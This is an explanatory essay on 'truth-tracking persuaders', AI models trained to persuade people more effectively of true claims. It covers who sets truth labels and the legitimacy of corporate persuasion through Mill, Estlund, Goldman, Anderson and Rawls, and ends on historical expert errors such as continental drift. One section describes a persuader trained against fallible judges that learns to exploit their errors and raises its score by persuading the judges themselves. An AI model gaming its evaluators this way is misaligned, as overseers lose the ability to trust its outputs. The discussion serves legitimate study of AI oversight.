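# Who decides what counts as true when AI is trained to persuade people of the truth

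## What is a truth-tracking persuader, and at what points does someone decide what is true?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write and converse from huge bodies of text, and they can change what people believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which talking with a model weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and others in which models moved political opinions as effectively as expert consultants did. Nothing guarantees that this ability favours the truth, and the paper itself found only limited evidence that a model argues better for true answers than for false ones.

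Some researchers would like AI developers to deliberately make models better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones, an advantage called asymmetric persuasion. A truth-tracking persuader is a model whose training or instructions give it that advantage. Building one requires truth labels, which mark claims as true or false, or give them a score in between, and are used to train, test or police a model. The labeller may be the developer, a panel of experts, a fact-checking organisation, an official body or another AI. Many people would care who labels the claim "raising the minimum wage reduces employment", though hardly anyone minds who marks "the Earth is flat" as false.

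### What the asymmetry is for

Lukas Finnveden proposed the measure in August 2024 in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on how AI could help or harm the way a society forms its beliefs. It compares how well a model persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. He wants the first to be high relative to the second because he thinks it is typically better for people to be convinced of true things than of false ones. He notes that this may not happen by itself, because it is easier to measure whether a model has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, and developers tend to get better at what they can measure.

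Let T be the share of listeners a model persuades when it argues for true claims, and F the share when it argues for false ones. The asymmetry is T − F. Finnveden's comparison with "anything" is T minus the average share persuaded across all the claims in a test, which equals (1 − s)(T − F) if a share s of those claims is true. The two measures therefore always agree on the direction of the advantage, though the size of the second also depends on the mix of claims. Nobody can compute T or F until someone has sorted the claims into true and false.

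An earlier version of the idea appears in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. It responded to writers who wanted to fight false beliefs with gripping documentaries and emotional appeals. Alexander called these tools, like violence, symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. For example, a health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man saved from an asbestos-related cancer by tobacco-funded research. He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, when people are charitable and willing to listen, the side that is right can bring better evidence. Without asymmetric weapons, Alexander argued, the best anyone can hope for is "to win by coincidence".

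Alexander's asymmetry comes from the method of honest debate, so neither party has to know beforehand who is right. If a developer instead trains a model on truth labels, the asymmetry comes from the labels, so someone has to decide who is right before the first conversation.

An asymmetry can also favour the wrong side. The forum LessWrong's entry on Alexander's term, *Asymmetric Weapons* (2021), records Davis Kingsley's warning that some strategies favour the "bad guys". Training can also produce an asymmetry with no clear connection to truth. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice assistants argued either that feminism has not gone far enough or that it has gone too far. They argued coherently, used evidence and changed opinions more on the "not far enough" side, but hedged and changed the subject on the other. The researchers theorise that the "too far" instruction clashed with a leaning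 the models already had, and they warn that positions in line with a model's training may gain coherence "regardless of merit". The experiment covers only one topic and does not prove this theory, and one side may simply have had better arguments. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent judgement of which side was right, and people do not agree on who could make that judgement about feminism.

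### One claim, five decisions

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards against AI falsehoods, uses the effect of minimum wages on unemployment as an example of reasonable disagreement, where people confidently hold contradictory answers and nobody is making an obvious error. Before the claim that raising the minimum wage reduces employment gets into a persuasive model, it passes at least five points where a person or a system decides something about its truth.

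Someone first has to decide whether the claim goes on the list of questions. Jones and colleagues used 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, all with objectively correct answers. That is sensible in an experiment, but a developer could infer little about wages from an advantage for truth on physics puzzles. *TriEval* (2026) describes TruthfulQA as a test of 817 questions built on common misconceptions, so its makers had to decide which popular beliefs are misconceptions. An economist who thinks the evidence of job losses is overwhelming might add "minimum wages cause no job losses" to such a list, and a colleague might add the opposite claim. The dataset in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classes flat-earth claims and denial of evolution as scientific misinformation, dark matter and consciousness as open scientific questions, and contested policy positions as political matters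 on which a model should have no strong answer of its own. The minimum wage claim would probably be classed as political because politicians fight over it, even though whether employment falls is a question of fact.

Whoever writes the question also picks its wording, which can be ambiguous. "Reduces employment" could mean any measurable loss or a large one, among teenagers or all workers, after a rise of 5% or 50%. Evans and colleagues give the simpler example of Mount Everest, which is the biggest mountain in the world by height but not by volume. They propose that evaluators weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the claim that way, which requires another judgement.

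Someone also has to choose the labels, which need not be just "true" and "false". *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) includes prompts for having an AI model grade statements on a scale like that of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. On this scale, "true" means accurate with nothing significant missing, and "half true" means partly accurate but lacking important details or context. The middle grades are useful against paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are each true. One version of the prompt also includes "no verdict" for when there is too little information. With that option, a labeller could decline to rule on the minimum wage. Whoever designs the scale therefore partly decides the result, since a labeller given only "true" and "false" would have to pick one.

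Evans and colleagues suggest a different approach, which is to judge how confidently a statement is made as well as what it says. On questions that evaluators cannot settle, they would penalise a flat assertion that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but allow a model to say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce it much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently. They would presumably also penalise a flat assertion that raising the minimum wage *does* reduce employment. This works well for a model that answers questions, but less well for a persuader, because a model that has to keep conceding the other side's case has much less to persuade anyone of.

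A label has no effect on a model until a developer uses it. One method is to have the model imitate texts that people have selected and annotated for accuracy. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well, with the scores based on human judgements of truth. To train a persuader this way, a developer might have the model discuss the minimum wage with a listener and measure the listener's belief before and after. If the claim is labelled "true", the model is rewarded when the listener moves towards it and penalised when the listener moves away. If the label is "false", the reward and penalty are swapped, and if it is "no verdict", the model receives neither. Over many such conversations, the model learns to argue for claims labelled true and against those labelled false. The developer also has to choose how large the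 penalty for spreading a falsehood should be relative to the reward for spreading a truth. If the penalty is too small, training will mostly produce a model that can persuade people of anything.

Alternatively, the developer can skip the rewards and instruct a finished model to argue only for what is true. The model itself then labels claims as true or false, and its labels for claims about the minimum wage will depend on its earlier training.

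Public rules are the fourth point at which someone decides what is true. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version asks models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, but generally to take no stance on moral ones (OpenAI, 2025). Where a topic has several sides, a model should give each of them attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", two measures that can conflict. The wage dispute also fits both categories. Whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs looks like a factual question, while whether the government should raise it resembles OpenAI's own example about taxing the wealthy, where the approved answer gives both sides. A model following these rules is not a truth-tracking persuader. OpenAI tells it not to try to persuade users unasked,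 even against theories with no factual support, yet permits most persuasion on request. When a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the approved response argues for taxes because of the user's request, without any label of which side is true.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI trains and tests its models against the Spec, so changes to its rules affect training. *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, in part to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks "why does the minimum wage destroy jobs?" assumes a disputed claim, and someone at OpenAI has to decide whether that claim counts as an unsupported premise.

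An AI company's customer may make the last decision about what its model presents as true. Businesses build products on OpenAI's models and add their own instructions. In OpenAI's example, a business tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks for its opinion, the model answers "No" and argues against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally gives these businesses broad latitude, though it forbids some forms of intentional deception and sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT itself. A restaurant owners' association and a trade union could therefore each run a wage adviser on the same model and give workers confident but opposite accounts of the minimum wage.

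### Who the labellers are

Evans and colleagues name three broad kinds of evaluator: small groups of experts, decentralised groups such as Wikipedia's editors or the traders in a prediction market (where people bet on future events), and AI systems. Developers, fact-checkers and official bodies belong on the list too. These evaluators rely on quite different things and would probably treat the same claim differently.

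| Labeller | What the label relies on | Probable treatment of the minimum wage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff or hired raters | Company guidelines and the rater's own knowledge | Whatever the guidelines prescribe, perhaps a neutral summary |
| Expert panel | Research and the members' professional judgement | A verdict that depends on who sits on the panel |
| Fact-checking organisation | Documents, official data and interviews | A grade for one politician's exact words |
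| Official body | Legal authority and its own rules of evidence | A ruling that developers must follow |
| Wikipedia's editors | Published sources and open argument among volunteers | An article that lays out rival findings |
| Prediction market | Money staked on an outcome that someone can check later | A price on a narrower question, such as next year's employment in one state |
| Another AI model | Its training data and the wording of its prompt | An instant verdict that repeats patterns in earlier sources |

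All of these labellers make mistakes, and they are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's verdicts, some of them on more than 12,000 claims. Such a test counts a model as right when it agrees with PolitiFact. If a developer then used the best-scoring model to label a million new claims for training a persuader, PolitiFact's habits of judgement would shape that training, even though nobody at PolitiFact had looked at any of the claims or agreed to judge them.

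Official labellers raise a further worry. In Forethought's essay, Finnveden thinks a law against blatant AI falsehoods might do good if reasonable people applied it and set a high bar for "blatant", but he warns that it could be very bad if it were used to push political agendas.

### Truth and credibility

Evans and colleagues distinguish a truthful AI, which says only what is true, from an honest AI, which says only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. A rule that demands only honesty would also leave a loophole, because if false statements are advantageous, training may produce a system that sincerely believes them. An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing the statement with the world and can ignore the system's beliefs.

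A serious objection is that the evaluator has no direct access to the world either. The trainer can reward only a judge's verdict that a statement is true, and that verdict may be wrong. So training pushes the model towards statements that its judges find credible. When the judges are wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating their error, and the harder the developer trains it, the more such errors it will find and exploit. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The problem looks worse for a persuader than for an ordinary chatbot, because a persuader is trained to make claims seem credible. If the judges read its arguments before they rule, it can raise its score by persuading them.

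Labelling errors reduce the model's advantage for truth. Suppose a labeller mislabels a share e of true claims and the same share of false ones. Suppose also that the model persuades people of claims marked "true" more often than claims marked "false" by a gap g, and that only the label affects its success. Its real advantage for truth is then (1 − 2e) × g, so with 10% errors, a measured gap of 40 points corresponds to a real gap of 32. That figure is an average across all claims, and on the mislabelled ones the model argues for the falsehood with its full skill.

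Evans and colleagues concede that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism would make errors. Their standard therefore targets "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Someone still has to estimate that likelihood. As procedural remedies, they propose that the developer be able to present evidence, that evaluators publish much of their reasoning, and that many verdicts stay provisional and come up for review.

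The objection also proves less than it seems to. Exams and scientific journals can reward only what their judges find credible, but few people conclude that they have nothing to do with truth. The objection does show that a truth-tracking persuader can be no better than its judges and the procedure for correcting them. Evans and colleagues anticipated a harder version of the problem, in which the AI understands a subject better than its evaluators do. The evaluators must then either penalise claims they cannot verify, losing the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept them, leaving the system free to lie.

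### Kinds of claim

The quality of the judges matters more for some claims than for others. A claim is settled if nearly all competent investigators accept it after thorough study, whatever the public thinks. Evans and colleagues use much the same test, and add that the study may take a few minutes or many years of expertise. A claim is contested if competent investigators disagree about it. If only the public or politicians dispute a claim, it is publicly disputed, and may still be settled. Evolution is the standard example. Evans and colleagues observe that powerful interests would like to influence the verdict on evolution and intelligent design, but the evidence is not ambiguous. The minimum wage involves both powerful interests and ambiguous evidence.

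Confusing settled questions with contested ones does harm either way. A labeller who treats evolution as contested creates false balance by presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. If a developer treats its own view of the minimum wage as settled, it creates a developer-set orthodoxy, a set of opinions the model promotes because the developer chose them. Applying the definitions still requires someone to decide who counts as a competent investigator, and on the minimum wage an economist, a union researcher and a restaurant owner might disagree about that.

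Value questions need separate treatment. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but whether the government should raise the minimum wage also depends on how one weighs better pay for those who keep their jobs against the losses of those who do not. Employment figures cannot settle how to weigh them. Many everyday claims mix facts and values. "The minimum wage hurts the poor" combines a prediction about jobs and incomes with a view about what counts as hurting a group in which some gain and others lose. A labeller who marks the whole sentence "true" presents a value judgement as a finding. Developers sometimes rule on values openly. OpenAI, for example, tells its models to state clearly that slavery is wrong. Few would object to that, but it shows that developers can use the same methods to give models moral verdicts as easily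 as factual ones.

### Answering and persuading

Some people would object to the persuader even if an honest panel of economists gave the minimum wage claim a label that later research bore out. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can weigh the answer, ignore it or ask elsewhere, but a persuader sets out to change the person's mind and can choose its arguments to suit them. Evans and colleagues point out that speakers have so far had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring their words to each one. With conversational AI, a small group could start millions of personalised conversations. Finnveden warns in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) that if AI becomes very good at persuasion, people's beliefs might depend less on what is true and more on what the systems' controllers want them to believe.

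A supporter of truth-tracking persuaders can reply that models will persuade people whatever anyone decides, and that a tilt towards the truth is better than no tilt or a tilt towards whoever pays. A critic can answer that being right does not give a company legitimacy, the right to exercise power over others. Shaping what people hear or believe without asking them, in order to make their beliefs truer, is epistemic paternalism, even if the resulting beliefs are true. On this view, a company that only answers a question about the minimum wage owes the public reasonable accuracy, but one that sets out to persuade millions of people of its answer needs a justification beyond the answer's accuracy.

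## What would give anyone the right to decide?

Suppose regulators have approved a new vaccine against a serious childhood illness, and public health officials want more than 95% of children vaccinated to stop the illness spreading. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a paper on the ethics of persuasive AI, Robin McKenna imagines the officials using a chatbot to persuade hesitant parents. Now suppose a private company owns the chatbot, has trained it on truth labels, and has labelled as true the claim that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks for healthy children.

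The chatbot tells no lies and hides no evidence. When a parent asks for the case for vaccination, it argues skillfully and fits its reasons to the parent's worries, but when asked for the case against, it gives an accurate but flat list of objections, each with a reply. Even if the label is correct, the company still needs an answer for a parent who asks what right it has to do this. Philosophers have mostly discussed who may censor or command. The chatbot does neither, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to it.

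### Mill on silencing, and on arguing badly

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against a central judge of truth in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that an authority wants to suppress may be true. The authority will deny this, but it can be wrong, and by refusing to let the opinion be heard, it treats its own certainty as absolute certainty. By an "assumption of infallibility", Mill meant deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure of the answer.

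Mill raised a good objection to his own argument. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, and nobody concludes that they should do nothing, so by the same reasoning they should also be free to suppress opinions they believe to be false and harmful. Mill answered that people may act on an opinion because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded. An authority that prevents people from trying to refute an opinion loses its grounds for being confident in it.

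On a strict reading, the vaccine chatbot passes Mill's test. Critics can publish, parents can read them, and the company can say that it is acting on a claim that survived clinical trials and regulatory review. But an opinion can be legal and available and still get a poor hearing. How close this comes to silencing the critics depends on how many people could notice that they are right. Suppose the critics have found a real side effect that the trials missed, and 1,000 doctors hear of it. If each doctor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of investigating after hearing the objection argued well, the chance that at least one investigates is about 63%. If hearing a weak version instead cuts each doctor's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one investigates falls to about 10%. With 100,000 doctors, an investigation is almost certain either way. The figures are invented and assume that doctors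 decide independently, but the example suggests that Mill's argument is still strong for a new vaccine with few specialists and much weaker for one that researchers have studied worldwide for decades.

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty*, Mill also asks for more than an absence of censorship. On open political questions, such as property against equality, he wanted people to defend both sides with "equal talent and energy", and a truth-tracking persuader breaks that rule by design. He thought people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and will do their utmost to defend them, not only from their own teachers, with refutations attached. The chatbot's flat list of arguments and replies is almost exactly what he objected to.

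Mill did not demand this in mathematics, where the wrong side has no arguments. In natural science, he thought that a rival explanation was always possible, and that people do not understand the grounds of their own opinion until they know why the rival fails. He also believed that rejected opinions often contain part of the truth, and with vaccines there is a real danger of overlooking that part. The company's label can be right about healthy children in general while the critics are right that children with a particular allergy should wait. Training that rewards the chatbot for moving parents towards the label gives it no reward for discussing the exception at length.

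Mill's claim about decay applies even if the label leaves nothing out. He argued that people hold a true belief as a "dead dogma" when nobody challenges it. They cannot say why it is true, they gradually forget what it means, and they may drop it at the first plausible argument against it. A parent persuaded by the chatbot might therefore give in to the first articulate sceptic they meet. Mill's main evidence was the history of religious creeds, which he thought had weakened once believers no longer had to defend them. That is weak evidence about vaccine beliefs, but a developer could test the claim by checking, some weeks later, whether persuaded parents can explain their reasons and defend them against a skilled opponent.

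McKenna thinks Mill asks a lot of individuals, but agrees that something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society can give the reasons on both sides. McKenna also finds it hard to explain how today's AI would cause that. One vaccine chatbot would not cause it while immunologists still know the objections.

Mill accepted that the number of undisputed truths would grow, and welcomed it. He regretted only that people would lose practice in defending them, and wanted teachers to find some "contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a learner as an eager opponent would. A chatbot could do this very well by playing a committed critic whenever a parent asked. But the developer would then have to train it to argue skilfully against vaccination, a skill that asymmetric persuasion is supposed to hold back. Some parents would end up with a firmer true belief and others with a false one, and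 Mill gives no way to predict which group would be larger.

### Estlund's expert and boss

The authority Mill describes may be wrong. David Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that even if an authority is right, that alone does not entitle it to rule. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But he calls the inference that those people may therefore rule the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

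Since most people have never consented to their government, Estlund looks for another basis for its power. He proposes that any justification for that power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. An objection that rests on a wish to dominate other races, for example, does not qualify. But a view can qualify even if it is false, so Estlund argues that even if the pope has a direct line to God's will, no one may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he applied the same reasoning to economists. Reasonable citizens could doubt that economists would decide well, and Estlund thought this was enough to defeat the economists' claim to authority, whether or not he shared the doubts.

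In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund wrote that the question "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. His model is the jury trial. A proper verdict binds jailers and would-be vigilantes even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would feel bound by it in the same way. Estlund therefore thinks accuracy helps to justify power, provided that it comes from a procedure that people with different views could accept.

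The company can reply that its chatbot doesn't command anyone. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and legitimacy, more narrowly than usual, as the moral permissibility of a state's issuing and enforcing its commands. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he also denies that knowing better can by itself justify "coercing me to obey". A parent can close the chat, so Estlund's argument does not show that the company needs public authority before it argues for vaccination, any more than it shows that a doctor or a charity does.

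The argument applies in full once someone adds compulsion. If a school made hesitant parents finish a session with the chatbot, or a government ordered every developer to use its vaccine labels, "our experts are right" would be a poor answer to a parent who asked why. Persuasion can also lead to compulsion more slowly, because parents vote. A chatbot that persuades millions of them first that the vaccine works and then that the state should require it has helped to decide what the state will command. Estlund's theory gives no figure for how much private influence of this kind is too much. On his principles, a parent's distrust of drug manufacturers could easily be mistaken and still be a qualified objection, but the theory does not specify exactly which views are disqualified, so the company cannot use it to determine whether this one is.

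A different difficulty, which Peter raises in *Political Authority and Expertise*, is that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. This is a small worry when the question is whether the vaccine prevents illness, since trials can answer that, but a larger one when the question is whether making it compulsory would raise uptake or provoke resistance.

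### Goldman's judge and jury

Alvin Goldman's 1991 defence of epistemic paternalism starts with an example from the courtroom. Ordinarily, someone who controls evidence and can easily share it should share all of it. But a judge may keep hearsay, past crimes and testimony about a defendant's character from a jury, because jurors might give such evidence too much weight and will judge more accurately without it. Goldman concludes that withholding evidence is sometimes right if it makes people more likely to believe the truth.

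The judge interferes with the jurors' inquiry and does not ask them first. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* calls the second element the non-consultation condition and gives the example of pupils who were not consulted about their curriculum. The vaccine chatbot meets this condition if nobody tells parents about the tilt.

Whether the chatbot interferes is less clear. If it left out a true figure about side effects because parents tend to overreact to it, it would be doing what the judge does. Arguing harder for one side without hiding any evidence would be milder. But George Tsai has argued that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. His example is a father who distrusts his daughter's judgement and overwhelms her with reasons to choose law school over a graduate degree in philosophy. A chatbot could do the same to a tired parent, and could keep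 going for longer than any father could.

Epistemic paternalism may also be easier to defend in a courtroom than elsewhere. A judge who excludes evidence follows published rules, lawyers for both sides can contest the decision, and a higher court can review it. A developer that quietly tunes its model has similar power without these checks, so Goldman's example gives it little support until it sets up equivalent ones.

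Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds a practical difficulty. Hiding evidence to correct one belief may spoil another, because the same evidence can bear on several questions. In Joshi's example, Mustard wants to convince Peacock that Wadsworth committed a murder, which is true. He does not mention that a witness saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening, because Peacock would make too much of it. But Peacock knows about Scarlett's job and gambling debts, and with the missing fact she would have worked out that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Similarly, a chatbot might give a parent the right view of a vaccine in general by omitting a rare reaction to one ingredient. But if her own child once reacted badly to that ingredient, she might not realise that the child should see a doctor first.

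Joshi argues that to avoid such spillovers, a paternalist must know both the subject and what the listener already knows. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask parents questions, but they will not always know what is worth mentioning. This is a strong reason for the chatbot not to withhold evidence. It is a much weaker reason for the chatbot not to argue for a conclusion after giving all the evidence.

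Goldman measured success by true belief. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* is broadly sympathetic to his position but argues that certain ways of knowing have special value, which brings the debate back towards Mill. A test of persuasion counts a parent who accepts the vaccine on the chatbot's word the same as one who could explain why it is safe, though the second parent is better off.

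### Judging whom to believe

Most parents cannot check a vaccine trial themselves, even with a chatbot. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how lay people should decide which of two rival experts to believe. He identifies five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

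These tests work reasonably well for choosing between a paediatrician and a celebrity who opposes vaccines. They are harder to apply to a persuasive chatbot. Its arguments are weak evidence because it was trained to make them convincing, whether or not the label behind them is right. Agreement from other chatbots means little if their developers took labels from the same source. The chatbot has no medical degree, though an outside body could certify it. A parent could learn more from the maker's interests and the chatbot's track record, but only if the maker publishes who paid for the vaccine labels and how often its earlier labels proved wrong.

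Modern laws rely on science that ordinary citizens cannot assess directly. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson observes that lay people mostly decide what to believe "by judging whom to believe". She argues that such laws can still be democratically legitimate if citizens can reliably recognise a consensus of trustworthy experts.

Her method begins with expertise, which she ranks from lay people through scientists in other fields to the leading researchers in the field itself. The citizen then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents, and for signs of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or refusing to share data. Finally, the citizen checks whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson recommends that lay people suspend judgement until these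 experts agree, then accept the consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent.

Anderson applied the method to global warming and found it easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. But she also reports that American public opinion lagged behind the scientific consensus, so people may not use the method even when they can. It may also be harder than she suggests. Many school leavers would not know how to find a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and little has been published about a new vaccine in the first months of an epidemic.

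Chatbots make the method even harder to use. Anderson treats it as a sign of irresponsibility when a speaker answers an objection by repeating the original claim, as when an evolution denier hears about a sequence of whale fossils and says again that no transitional fossils exist. A language model will rarely fail that test, since it can produce something that looks like a reply to almost any objection. Anderson's method also has citizens search the web independently, but a parent who asks the vaccine chatbot which vaccine experts to trust is relying on the source she was trying to check.

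Even where the method works, it gives parents a reason to rely on experts but doesn't give a company the right to press the experts' conclusions on them. Anderson's argument fully supports a chatbot that shows parents the consensus and explains how to check it, but a chatbot that tailors its case to each parent's fears needs further justification.

### Rawls and uncontroversial science

John Rawls, whose work Estlund draws on, seems to offer a way around these disputes. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens should justify their most basic political arrangements to one another with reasons that others could accept. They may appeal to common sense, widely accepted beliefs, and the uncontroversial methods and conclusions of science. Rawls did not intend the rule for advice to parents, but a developer could adopt it voluntarily and let its chatbot argue only from uncontroversial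 findings. The company would then seem to need no opinion of its own about what is true.

Under this rule, the chatbot could argue for some claims about vaccination but not others. After good trials, it could argue that the vaccine prevents severe illness. It might also be allowed to argue that the benefits outweigh the risks for a healthy five-year-old, if specialists agree. "Parents should vaccinate" adds a judgement about what parents owe to their own and other people's children, and "the state should require vaccination" adds a view about liberty. The chatbot would have to stop trying to persuade when the conversation reached either of these claims.

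But someone has to rule that a finding is uncontroversial before the chatbot can use it. If the test is whether the public disputes it, a well-funded campaign can disqualify any finding by stirring up doubt. If the test is whether scientists dispute it, someone must again choose the scientists and decide how many have to agree. An immunologist and a statistician who studies side effects may give different answers about the five-year-old. Mill saw this difficulty when he wrote that people who would forbid anyone to question a doctrine because it is certain really mean that "they are certain that it is certain".

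Judging whether a claim is controversial is often easier than judging whether it is true. A clerk who cannot interpret a clinical trial can count the regulators that have approved the vaccine. But deciding whether a claim is controversial is still a judgement, and vaccine sceptics will contest the clerk's. Wherever the line is drawn, the labeller still has power under Rawls's rule, but uses it earlier, when deciding which claims count as controversial.

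### The companies' position

Recent philosophical work on AI persuasion focuses more on the companies behind it. McKenna rejects the idea that people are irrational to let an AI persuade them. Someone who hears good arguments against higher taxes from a chatbot, and becomes less confident that taxes should rise, is responding to evidence in the ordinary way. But people depend on a "marketplace of arguments", which ideally gives them a representative sample of the arguments on each side. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, and very few companies can afford to build leading models, so McKenna worries that those few could determine which arguments people hear and how often. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well and promoted only what they took to be true.

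The argument does not depend on AI becoming much more persuasive than people. McKenna doubts that will happen, but *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and describes as plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If so, the companies would have more power than McKenna supposes, and telling a parent that she can always close the chat would be less reassuring.

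McKenna also uses the vaccine case to argue that a list of ethical conditions wouldn't settle the matter. A natural condition is that the AI persuade people only of true things. People who doubt the vaccine will deny that the chatbot meets this condition, and may end up campaigning against the chatbot as well as the vaccine. This is a good argument against relying on conditions that mention truth, but a weaker one against procedural conditions, such as requiring a company to publish its labels. A sceptic and an immunologist can agree on whether the company has published them even if they disagree about what the labels should be.

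### Conditions for a legitimate persuader

These arguments differ, but they support some of the same procedural conditions. Meeting those conditions would bring a company's persuasion much closer to being permissible, though it would not give the company authority over anyone.

The first is disclosure. Critics cannot refute a label they do not know about, and parents cannot apply Goldman's or Anderson's tests to a source whose interests and record are secret. Disclosure also makes the chatbot more informative. Suppose the company mislabels 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and the chatbot argues unprompted only for claims labelled true. It will be nine times as likely to argue for a true claim as for a false one. A parent who knows this and starts out undecided can be 90% confident in a claim before weighing the chatbot's arguments, provided the error rates were measured on claims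 of the same kind. She cannot draw this conclusion if she does not know whether the chatbot is following a label or an advertiser's instructions.

A private developer can meet most of this condition by itself. It can disclose the tilt to users during the conversation, publish its labels on major public questions, name the people who chose and paid for them, and keep a record of the labels it reverses. Outsiders would still need enough access to confirm that the company trained the model as it said.

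Consent is harder to establish. Estlund rejects John Locke's idea that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits, because nobody can consent to something without realising it. By the same reasoning, users do not consent to persuasion by accepting terms of service that mention it deep in the text. A developer could leave persuasion off until the user turns it on, and make it easy to turn off again. The choice would also have to be free, and it would not be if parents who refused could no longer book a doctor's appointment. But a parent cannot consent on behalf of her neighbours, and what she comes to believe affects their risk of infection and the laws they live under.

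People must also be able to contest a label. Someone with evidence against the vaccine label needs a place to submit it, a reasoned reply, and a decision-maker who can change the label. A company can provide the first two, but it is badly placed to judge its own work, especially if it has used that work to sell a product. Relying on a single outside arbiter is also risky. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture such a mechanism, or that society's idea of the truth could accidentally become fixed. They would let AI systems propose alternative theories, and would not bind those who judge truthfulness closely to precedent. Which bodies could do this well is a separate question, but the company cannot make one independent simply by appointing it.

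Finally, parents need alternatives that the company does not control. Mill wanted people to hear opponents in their own words, and Anderson's method requires independent sources. A developer can link to the critics' best statement of their case and refuse exclusive contracts with health services, but it cannot create its own competitors or make them label claims differently. If all the leading companies adopted the same vaccine labels, a parent who switched between chatbots would get the same advocacy from each.

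A newspaper that campaigns for vaccination without asking anyone's permission already meets most of these terms, so they are less strict than they may seem. It states its opinion openly, readers choose to buy it, and its rivals can print the opposite view. A developer that disclosed its AI's slant, asked users first and had many competitors would have much the same claim to persuade. If it were one of a few companies supplying most people's answers, it would also need someone outside the company with the power to overrule it.

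## How often do the judges of truth turn out to be wrong?

An outside body that can overrule a company's truth labels is more useful if the labels are often wrong, but nobody has a general figure for how often they would be. Historians have documented cases in which experts rejected a true claim. These cases help explain how experts go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Researchers have measured rates of error and disagreement in narrower areas such as medicine and fact-checking, but those rates don't cover settled claims.

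### Four claims that experts rejected

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and later drifted apart. Their edges fit together, and scientists had already found very similar fossils and rock formations on widely separated continents, according to the historian Naomi Oreskes in *Continental Drift*. American earth scientists nevertheless united against the theory and called it "unscientific", according to Oreskes's *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999). Their European colleagues were more receptive.

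Some of the objections to Wegener's theory of continental drift were sound. He had suggested that the Earth's rotation or the pull of the tides might move the continents, and Discover's *Continental Drift* includes the attack on that idea among many valid criticisms made at a 1926 conference in New York. Other reactions had little to do with evidence. The president of the American Philosophical Society called the theory "utter, damned rot". Historians still disagree about why geologists rejected it. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common view that the 1926 meeting turned American geologists against Wegener, since they had discussed drift extensively before then. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, argues that the lack of a mechanism was not the reason. She also rejects the idea that the field wasn't ready, because its existing theories of how mountains form were already in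 trouble.

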